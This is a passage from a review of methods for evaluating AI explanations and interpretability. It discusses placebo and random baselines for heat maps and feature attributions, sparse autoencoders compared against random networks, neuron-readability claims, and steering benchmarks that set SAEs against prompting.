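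SHAP's remaining lead of 9.3 points may not come from its charts either, because the three methods explained different pairs of models. With 27 features, the two SHAP models had accuracy scores of 0.65 and 0.29 on the New York listings, while the two ridge models had 0.61 and 0.46. A wider gap makes the better model easier to pick, perhaps just from the errors shown. With 19 features, the ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440, so neither was much better than the other. A cleaner design would give each method its own placebo group that sees the same two models.

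The team set out to test three assumptions: that simpler models are more interpretable, that a method that works on any model will suit any data, task and user, and that any explanation is better than none. The results count against the first two, because ridge regression, the simplest method, came first with 19 features and last with 27. The third is harder to judge because the experiment had no group without explanations. However, with 27 features, people did 13.5 points worse with ridge charts than with random ones, which suggests that a real explanation can mislead people.

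### Heat maps on three tasks

Colin and colleagues included a group that saw no explanations and a group that saw explanations that did not depend on the model. They collected data online from 1,150 people and, after screening, analysed about 240 in each of three scenarios, or roughly 30 per condition. Participants studied five photographs with the network's predictions, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its output for seven new photographs without maps. They did this three times, and each person saw only one type of explanation.

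In one scenario, a network had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In another, a network separated leaves from two plant families that people cannot easily tell apart by shape. In the third, a standard ImageNet classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, the team chose photographs so that half of each network's predictions were wrong, so knowing the animals did not help.

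The model-blind group saw maps of what stands out visually in a photograph, to test whether any kind of map would make people pay more attention. The table shows average accuracy over the three tests, and an asterisk marks a significant improvement over no explanation.

| Maps during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Model-blind | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
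| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |

The husky result is the clearest evidence in this section that heat maps can help people. Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points over no explanation and by 24 over the model-blind map, so neither extra attention nor a hint about the photograph can explain the gain. For leaves, the best maps raised accuracy by about 10 points over no explanation and 8 over the model-blind map. For foxes, no method made a significant difference, and average accuracy was lower with five of the six methods than without maps.

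Colin and colleagues conclude from the model-blind scores that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is weak. The model-blind group scored 3 to 4 points lower than the group without maps in two scenarios, which is not much larger than the standard error of the difference, and it scored slightly higher in the leaves scenario.

The team also found that deletion, a common faithfulness metric, did not predict which methods would help people. The relationship was, if anything, slightly negative, and some of the least useful methods for huskies and leaves had among the best deletion scores. With only six methods per scenario, the negative direction could easily be chance. Deletion may also have failed to predict usefulness because its rankings depend heavily on the reference input. Researchers still can't use a good deletion score as evidence that a method will help people.

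### Trust without information

People's trust in a system is easier to measure than their performance, but an empty explanation can increase trust. In a well-known 1978 experiment, Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone go ahead of them. For a small request, 60% agreed when the person asking gave no reason, 94% when the person said they were in a rush, and 93% when the person gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies."

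Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebo explanations with a mock-up of a nutrition app. They divided 30 people into groups that saw real explanations, placebo explanations or none. One placebo read, "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The median answer was higher with either kind of explanation than with none on nearly all the questions about trust, and placebo and real explanations received similar ratings.

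The placebo may also have changed what people did. They were choosing meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the no-explanation group picked it, but four of the ten people in each of the other groups did. With groups this small, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as four to none about 9% of the time. Eiband and colleagues gave only descriptive results because the groups were small, and they recommended placebo baselines for future studies.

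Trust can also be too low. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. A faithful explanation of a strange but accurate model could therefore make people trust it too little.

*Beyond Satisfaction* measured both satisfaction and performance. Its 189 participants practised choosing the age at which someone should claim US Social Security to receive the most money. After each attempt, one group read the reason for the correct answer, for example that people who expect long lives should claim later. A second group read a placebo that restated what they already knew, and a third read no explanation. In a later test without explanations, the average error was 2.52 years for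 the explanation group, 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for the group given no explanation.

The real explanations clearly beat the placebo (p = 0.0025), yet the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent. The advantage of real explanations over no explanation was significant for the bonuses people earned (p = 0.036) but not for errors (p = 0.073). The team treated any difference below half a year as negligible when it declared the placebo equivalent to no explanation. By that standard, the 0.35-year advantage of real explanations over none is also negligible.

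The researchers wrote the explanations themselves from the rules of the task, so the experiment was closer to a lesson than to a test of an explanation method. The placebo group was no more satisfied with the practice session than the group that read nothing, which casts some doubt on the idea that any explanation pleases people. An earlier chess experiment in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* had the same result. Empty explanations may not reliably increase satisfaction, but satisfaction is still a poor substitute for performance because it doesn't distinguish them from good ones.

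### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn the output of a method such as SHAP into fluent text, which makes a placebo especially easy to overlook. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested such texts with a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations and also took the place of human participants, judging which of four ranges the forecast's error fell into. The placebo was an explanation written for a different week.

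The judges were right 45.0% of the time with no text, 45.8% with the placebo and 47.9% with the real explanation, but these differences were not significant. Their average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no text, 3.90 with the placebo and 3.95 with the real explanation. The paper attributes the increase to the presence of text rather than its content. The data fit this interpretation but don't establish it, because the placebo's effect on confidence narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

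In another of the paper's experiments, the judges had to say whether a forecast was reliable. Lukassen and colleagues had altered some of the inputs so that the forecasts no longer reflected real consumption. The judges identified 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation, but only 15% with one. On unaltered inputs, explanations raised accuracy from 95.0% to 98.3%. The explanations therefore seem to have made the judges more likely to call any forecast reliable. Average accuracy across the two kinds of input fell from 62.5% to about 57%. People may react differently, so the paper calls for studies with human users.

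The evidence from studies with people is so far no more encouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), when shown only the AI's prediction, 24 of 80 participants made more accurate decisions than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations designed to persuade, though this analysis was exploratory.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured people's accuracy after they saw an AI's prediction and again after they saw an explanation, sometimes written by a language model. Accuracy stayed at 33.7% when the prediction was wrong and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right. People had already committed to an answer before they saw the explanation, so a separate group shown the prediction and explanation together might have used the explanation more.

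### Why explanations help with some tasks

One likely reason is that an attribution method shows which part of an image influenced the network but not which property of that part mattered. A heat map that highlights the snow behind a wolf shows people that the background matters, but one that highlights a fox's ear doesn't show whether the network responded to the ear's shape, size or colour. Participants in the study by Sixt and colleagues had the same trouble with highlighted animals.

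Colin and colleagues tested this account by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, using an automatic measure that approximates human judgement. The maps helped less when the regions looked more alike, and the similarity was high for the foxes with every method. This pattern fits the account, but it depends heavily on comparing three scenarios that also differed in many other ways. The maps' visual complexity did not explain the failure on foxes, although simpler maps were more useful for huskies.

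Task difficulty is another possible reason. People without maps did about equally badly on the huskies and the foxes, so both tasks left room for improvement. The husky network followed a rule that people could easily apply once they noticed it. The fox network's mistakes may follow no rule that anyone could learn from 15 photographs, in which case better maps would not help. To find out, researchers could test whether any display, such as a written description of the mistakes, lets people predict them.

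The effect of explanations also depends on what people already know. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed 16 experimental conditions in which people received AI advice with explanations. Expert dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with unexplained advice. By contrast, unaided people in Lai and Tan's deception task were right only 51.1% of the time. People who know so little about a task have more to gain from help and are also less able to tell a real explanation from a random one.

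People can also rely on prior knowledge instead of the explanation. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME and SHAP on a model that classifies homes by price. In a trial run, participants saw labels such as "crime rate" and used their own ideas about house prices instead of reading the chart. The researchers therefore renamed the features F1 to F5. This forced the 46 participants in the main study to use the explanations, but the study had no group without explanations, so it can't show that either method helped. Hiding the names also removes information that real users would have, so an explanation that helps people understand a feature called F4 may add nothing when the feature is labeled "crime rate".

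## Do learned concepts score higher than random ones?

A concept method identifies a direction in a network's activations and names it, for example "stripes". A single layer can have thousands of activations, which allow so many possible directions that some will track almost any property by chance. A random concept is therefore the natural baseline, and a few methods include one.

### Random pictures, labels and words

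The zebra example near the start of this report describes TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues published in 2018. The "stripes" direction, or concept vector v, is at right angles to the boundary that a linear classifier draws between striped and random pictures. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which a small step along v would raise the "zebra" score h:

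TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with ∇h · v > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

Here ∇h lists how sensitive h is to each activation.

A high score alone means little. If the layers above were linear, ∇h would be the same for every photograph, so every direction, even a meaningless one, would score exactly 0 or 1. Kim's team therefore retrain the vector many times, typically 500, with new random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. A random concept, which separates one set of random pictures from another, should average 0.5, because swapping the two sets reverses v and turns a score of s into 1 − s. "Stripes" passes if its scores fall consistently on one side of 0.5. With 500 runs, even an average of 0.52 may pass, so the size of the score matters as well as its significance.

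Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a random comparison for probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. High accuracy might mean that the activations contain the property, or that the probe has memorised which words are nouns. In their control task, each word gets a fixed random label, which the same kind of probe can learn only by memorising. They define

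selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe and a small neural network both identified about 97% of parts of speech correctly. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on randomly assigned ones, was about 26 points for the linear probe and under 5 for the neural network. The neural network learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

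Random words can also replace concepts. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text, classifies photographs more accurately if each class name is paired with several descriptions written by a language model, such as "which has a round shape". Roth, Kim and colleagues (*Waffling around for Performance*, 2023) replaced the descriptions with random words and characters and got comparable gains on many sets of images. A user who saw the original descriptions would probably think they were the reasons for CLIP's choice, but their meaning explains little of the improvement.

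### How researchers find and score concepts in a language model

TCAV needs someone to name the concept in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find concepts on its own. It is a small network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. The motivation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time.

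An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list z, most of whose entries are zero, and the decoder adds up the matching directions:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each entry of z is called a latent, and the function f keeps most of them at zero. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and the decoder determines what it adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training brings x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping only a few latents active. The usual measure of success is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average.

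An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to label, so researchers use language models to label them. One model reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a description, such as "terms related to measurements". Another model gets the description and predicts which new passages will activate the latent. In a version called fuzzing, it gets passages with some words marked and predicts whether the marked words activate the latent. If the predictions are accurate, the latent counts as interpretable.

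### Concepts in an untrained model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomised-network control to this procedure. They trained SAEs on several versions of each of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to about 7 billion learned weights. One version was the ordinary trained model, and another was the model before training. In two more, the team replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment (token) as it enters and leaves the model.

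They also needed a case that should score badly, so they kept the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. They then sampled 100 latents from every SAE and scored the latents' descriptions by fuzzing.

For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the case designed to fail scored near chance. In the smallest models, however, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. This agrees with earlier work on a one-layer model, where the scores separated trained from random networks.

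The descriptions of the random model's latents can be correct. A random network still receives the same embedding every time the word "serendipitous" appears, so an SAE can find a latent that is active only on that word, and a language model can describe it correctly. A good score therefore doesn't show that the network learned the concept.

Heap and colleagues found a measurement that does show a difference. If p_t is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

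H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A latent that is active on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. A latent with high entropy and a good description is harder to dismiss as responding to a single word, but high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality, since the case designed to fail had high entropy throughout.

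The subject matter may also affect the result. Heap and colleagues mention work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that a rare word is often a concept in itself, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, doesn't correspond to any one rare input.

### Finding features that researchers planted

The true concepts in a real model are unknown, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs, matching the number of latents and the number active at once to the data, and looked for the latent closest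 in direction to each true feature.

When all the features were equally common, three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features (cosine similarity above 0.8). The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be true of real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. With the frequencies the team used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, so an SAE that finds only those captures more than the 7–9% figure suggests. It would still miss the rare features, which might be the ones a safety researcher is looking for.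 The test with equally common features gives clearer evidence that an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the right directions.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features are correlated. But their test is already harder than a real model in one respect, because it has more active features per dimension. It has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, while the SAEs they trained on a real model had 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, about a third as many per dimension. They also ran the four designs on a separate benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again recovered the features best.

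### Freezing half of the autoencoder

For real activations, the team built three baselines by preventing part of an SAE from learning:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the directions are random and never change. The encoder learns when to use them.
- In the frozen-encoder version, a random projection determines what activates each latent. Only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.
- In the soft-frozen version, the decoder's directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder is free.

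They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four tests. The first two were explained variance and the accuracy of automated descriptions. The third, sparse probing, tests how well a classifier can recognise a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, from the single best latent. Guessing scores 0.5. The fourth, causal editing, replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else.

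The table gives the results for BatchTopK on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. All results except the description scores are averages of three training runs.

| Version | Explained variance | Description accuracy | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
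| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | Only in a chart | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | About 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But no single baseline achieves all three scores. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen version. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better than a frozen one in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Three runs per version are too few to establish that the two are equal in the remaining comparisons.

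The strictly frozen versions do much worse on editing than they appear to from the raw scores, because an edit that changed nothing would average about 0.5 (0 for the change and 1 for preservation). The fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above that baseline, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder 0.05. On the other model, Llama-3-8B, one frozen version failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing at exactly 0.5, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same design. Scores were also similar on the later layer of Gemma, but in both cases even the fully trained SAE barely works on the editing test.

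It also matters which half of the SAE is frozen, because description accuracy and probing depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. When the decoder is frozen, strictly or softly, the encoder can still be trained, so a high description score for those versions doesn't show that random concepts are interpretable. The frozen encoder is the right baseline for these two tests, and it did worse than the fully trained SAE. If about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on description accuracy, the average across all its latents was at most about 0.79, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. On probing, it kept about 62% of the trained SAE's lead over guessing. This is still a lot for concepts picked at random, but the paper gives a good explanation, which is that among 73,728 latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

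### How random is the soft-frozen version?

The soft-frozen version comes closest to the fully trained SAE overall, but its minimum cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. If a direction starts nearly perpendicular to a concept and turns 37 degrees towards it, their cosine rises to about 0.6, far higher than chance would produce.

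Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept has a probability of less than 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within the permitted range of any latent. That rules out a close match, but not a large learned component. They also tried tighter limits, which shows what the turning contributes. All the rows below use the same design, layer and method of drawing the random directions.

| Largest turn allowed | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
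|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen decoder) | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 18 degrees | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 26 degrees | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 37 degrees | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit (fully trained) | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

The first 18 degrees close about 62% of the gap in explained variance between the frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE, and about 75% of the gap in editing. Whatever the decoder learns in those 18 degrees accounts for most of its advantage over random directions, so the soft-frozen version is better described as a restricted SAE than as a random baseline. (The frozen decoder's higher explained variance in the earlier table, 0.570, also owes something to the real model, because the team drew those random directions to match the spread of its activations.)

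The team chose the soft-frozen design because ordinary SAEs behave similarly early in training. After a tenth of its training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their starting points. The team interprets this as a sign that SAEs succeed by making small adjustments to random directions, without discovering new ones. It could equally mean that the soft-frozen baseline is much like a partly trained SAE, in which case we should expect it to score well.

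Part of the argument still holds, because an 18-degree turn allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with a concept, yet editing still scored 0.681. A good editing score therefore does not show that any single direction matches a concept, which is what researchers assume when they label one latent and adjust it alone. Korznikov and colleagues say their findings criticise how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and examining the gap on each test separately. From their own results, a reader would conclude that sparse probing separates learned from random concepts poorly, and that reconstruction separates them well but does not show that the concepts are right.

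### Noisy and generous scores

A baseline can also tie with an SAE because the score is too noisy to separate them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same SAE five times on each test in SAEBench, the standard collection, changing only the random seed. He used the standard deviation s of the five scores to calculate the smallest difference between two single runs that would be significant at the 5% level, about 3.93 × s. This threshold was 0.035 for probing with one latent and 0.016 for automated descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues tested different SAEs, so the thresholds are only a rough guide to their results. Their 0.03 gap on probing is below the threshold for single runs, and their 0.02 gap on descriptions, which comes from single runs, is just above it.

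Chanin also trained 12 SAEs of one design, with three runs for each of four settings. Only 7 of 34 measurements reliably distinguished the settings, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, the best setting was different in each of the three runs. Two of the tests switch off latents linked to a concept and measure the effect on classifiers. SAEs scored lower on these tests the longer they trained, at least when 500 latents were switched off.

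The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Korznikov and colleagues used the 5-dataset version, so a better test might have separated their baselines more clearly from the fully trained SAEs.

A score can also be stable but too high. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that is active only on pictures of dogs and cats. In a common test, people look at the pictures that activate the neuron and judge whether the description fits. Both "animal" and the correct answer, "pet", get a perfect score, because the test includes no pictures of other animals, such as bears. The reverse test, which checks whether the neuron is active on pictures that fit the description, gives "dog" a perfect score. Intersection over union (IoU), the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the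 description divided by the number that do at least one, is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

They turned this into two checks inspired by Adebayo and colleagues' work on heat maps. One randomly removes half of a correct concept's labels, and the other adds extra ones. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. Of the 18 metrics they tested, 5 passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and the area under the precision–recall curve.

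Neither of the two main description scores in this section is on that list. Heap and colleagues used the area under a different curve (AUC), which failed, and Korznikov and colleagues used accuracy on 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. This accuracy can be high even when the description is too broad. Suppose a latent is active on one passage in 1,000, and its description fits all of those passages but also 5% of the rest. The description would be right on about 97.5% of the test passages. In 100,000 ordinary passages, though, it would fit the 100 that activate the latent and 4,995 that don't, so its IoU would be only 2%. If descriptions this vague can score well, so can random latents with only a loose theme. A stricter metric might widen the gap between trained and random models, or it might lower both scores equally.

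These scores also don't show whether a latent responds to the meaning of a passage or to its wording. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased passages and checked whether the same latents stayed active in SAEs for the language model GPT-2. Common latents almost always stayed active, but in the largest SAE, rare ones did so only 58.5% of the time. Allowing more latents to be active at once improved the reconstruction but made the rare ones less stable, so better reconstruction again didn't mean more dependable concepts.

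### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed uninterpretable. The most famous example, a neuron in the image classifier Inception V1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata proposes that most neurons have one main function, from which related ones develop. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself".

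Cammarata's main figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open language model. The audit treats a neuron's strong positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing. In 2023, his project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now puts the share with one main meaning at about 70%, based on a random sample of 500. The model hasn't changed, so the rise comes entirely from better tools and different criteria. The blogger thezvi makes a similar point in *I Can See Everything* about the jump from 1.7% to 90%, which is not a like-for-like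 comparison.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its example neurons still seem to mix meanings. He also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture.

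How many concepts a neuron represents depends on whether they are counted by the texts it responds to or by what it adds to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that adds the word "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron represents two unrelated concepts by the first definition but only one by the second. Using the second definition, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

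Testing random directions would show how loose the definition is. The 90% figure for neurons would be impressive if the same auditors, using the same tools, found one main job for 20% of random directions. If they found one for 80%, most of the result would reflect their willingness to see a theme. Cammarata's summary gives no matching figure for random directions or for an untrained network, so it doesn't answer Nanda's objection.

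*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion that followed in November, studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and did include random-direction baselines. The baselines appear in the part of the paper on what neurons compute, but its best-known figure comes from the part that tests descriptions. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the comparison was with random text. As with the SAE scores, a vague description can do well on such a test.

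Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised blocks increased prediction loss by only 2.9%. Random directions would not score zero here either. Activations rotated into random directions would roughly follow a bell curve, and the strongest 7.8% would still hold about 38% of the total squared activation. To score higher than random directions, the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations would need to hold more than that 38%, not just more than 7.8%.

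The result may also depend on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep when allowed the same 2.9% loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. A person would therefore have more neurons to read in a larger model, even if every neuron were readable.

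Some neurons may also look readable because words are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues showed that an SAE can find well-described latents in a random language model for this reason. The neuron that went from "diy" to "do it yourself" is evidence against this explanation, since the two share a meaning but not a spelling, though it is one example that Cammarata chose. Scoring the neurons of an untrained copy of Qwen3-32B in the same audit would show how much of the 90% depends on training.

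## Do concept methods beat simpler tools at practical tasks?

Researchers use description scores to compare one concept method with another, or a trained autoencoder with a partly random one, but these comparisons leave out the tools people would use if concept methods did not exist. Suppose an engineer wants a chatbot to bring up baseball. She could raise the activation of the SAE latent for baseball, or she could write "mention baseball" in the chatbot's instructions. An instruction has no latent to describe, so it can't have a description score, but a judge can grade the replies from both versions on the same scale.

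Moshkovitz and colleagues want the field to move towards judging explanations by how useful they are in work such as debugging and auditing. Researchers have now compared SAEs with simple tools in several evaluations of this kind, and the simple tools did better in most of them.

### Steering a model and detecting a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared more than a dozen methods on two tasks: steering, where the method has to make a language model work a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests, and concept detection, where it has to pick out the passages that contain the concept. The team tested two layers in each of two Google Gemma models, using existing SAEs for those layers, and sampled 500 concepts per layer from the automatic descriptions of the SAE's latents.

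One of the simplest methods is difference-in-means. The researcher collects activations h from passages with the concept (the set H⁺) and without it (H⁻), averages each set and subtracts:

w = (1/|H⁺|) Σ h⁺ − (1/|H⁻|) Σ h⁻

The result is a direction w, which Wu and colleagues scaled to length 1. They detected the concept with the dot product h·w and steered by replacing h with h + αw, where α sets the strength. Apart from choosing α, the method only requires computing two averages, here from 144 labelled examples per concept.

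A language model rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the request and whether it was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

The score is zero if any rating is zero, so an unsteered model would score close to zero because its answers would rarely mention the concept. The detection score (AUROC) is the probability that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

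| Method | How it works | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction, or a question to a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning through small learned changes to the activations | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning through small additions to the weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | Two averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
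| SAE | The latent whose description gave the concept | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE with selection | The latent that best separates the labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | A classifier trained on the activations | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | A classifier that sees only the text | – | 0.914 |

Wu and colleagues ran full fine-tuning only on the smaller model, with 20 concepts, where it scored 0.676. Prompting averaged about 0.71 on that model and 1.07 on the larger one, so prompting's lead over fine-tuning comes mostly from the larger model.

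Prompting steered better than the SAE on 94.5% of concepts, counting a tie as half a win. Difference-in-means also beat the SAE, but on only 58.7% of concepts, and both difference-in-means and the SAE steered far less well than prompting.

In detection, most of the SAE's deficit arises because the descriptions of its latents don't identify the right one, even though it usually exists. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and used the labelled examples to choose a latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap to difference-in-means. They acknowledge that the poor results are partly due to these automatic descriptions, which tend to name particular words and miss broader ideas.

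The detection task shows that SAEs with poor descriptions do badly, but it can hardly separate the good methods. The word-count classifier, which doesn't use the model at all, scored 0.914, almost level with the better SAE version and within 0.03 of the top score. GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages that contain the concepts, and Wu and colleagues say that word counts exploit statistical biases in such text.

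Success at detecting concepts did not carry over to steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering, and choosing a latent that detected the concept better did not improve steering at all. A direction can indicate that a concept is present without making the model talk about it.

### Choosing better latents

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers an explanation. Some latents respond to a pattern in the input, others have an understandable effect on the output, and few do both well. Automatic descriptions are based on the inputs that activate a latent, so they are a poor guide to which latents will steer well. Discarding latents with little effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold. The same improvement would raise AxBench's average from 0.165 to between 0.33 and 0.50, better than difference-in-means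 but still well below prompting.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a similar gain from selecting latents. On Gemma-2-9B, selection raised the SAEs' average steering score from 0.142 to 0.289, an improvement of 103.5% over their own earlier score. In AxBench, difference-in-means averaged 0.24 on the same model, LoRA 0.59 and prompting 1.07. The papers differ in their SAEs and concepts, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the doubled score may still be low compared with those for LoRA and prompting.

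Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe *Steering LLMs?* as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They replaced the automatic descriptions of latents with the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A latent got the tag "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They also required each latent to have some effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the 11 forums they used, the latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

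The LoRA and SAE scores are not directly comparable because LoRA was tested on AxBench's concepts and the SAEs on Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also scored higher on the tags, so they are probably easier to steer towards, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The SAEs had a further advantage because only the best matches were kept, while AxBench used a random sample. A fairer test would compute difference-in-means from the same tagged posts and steer towards the same 50 concepts.

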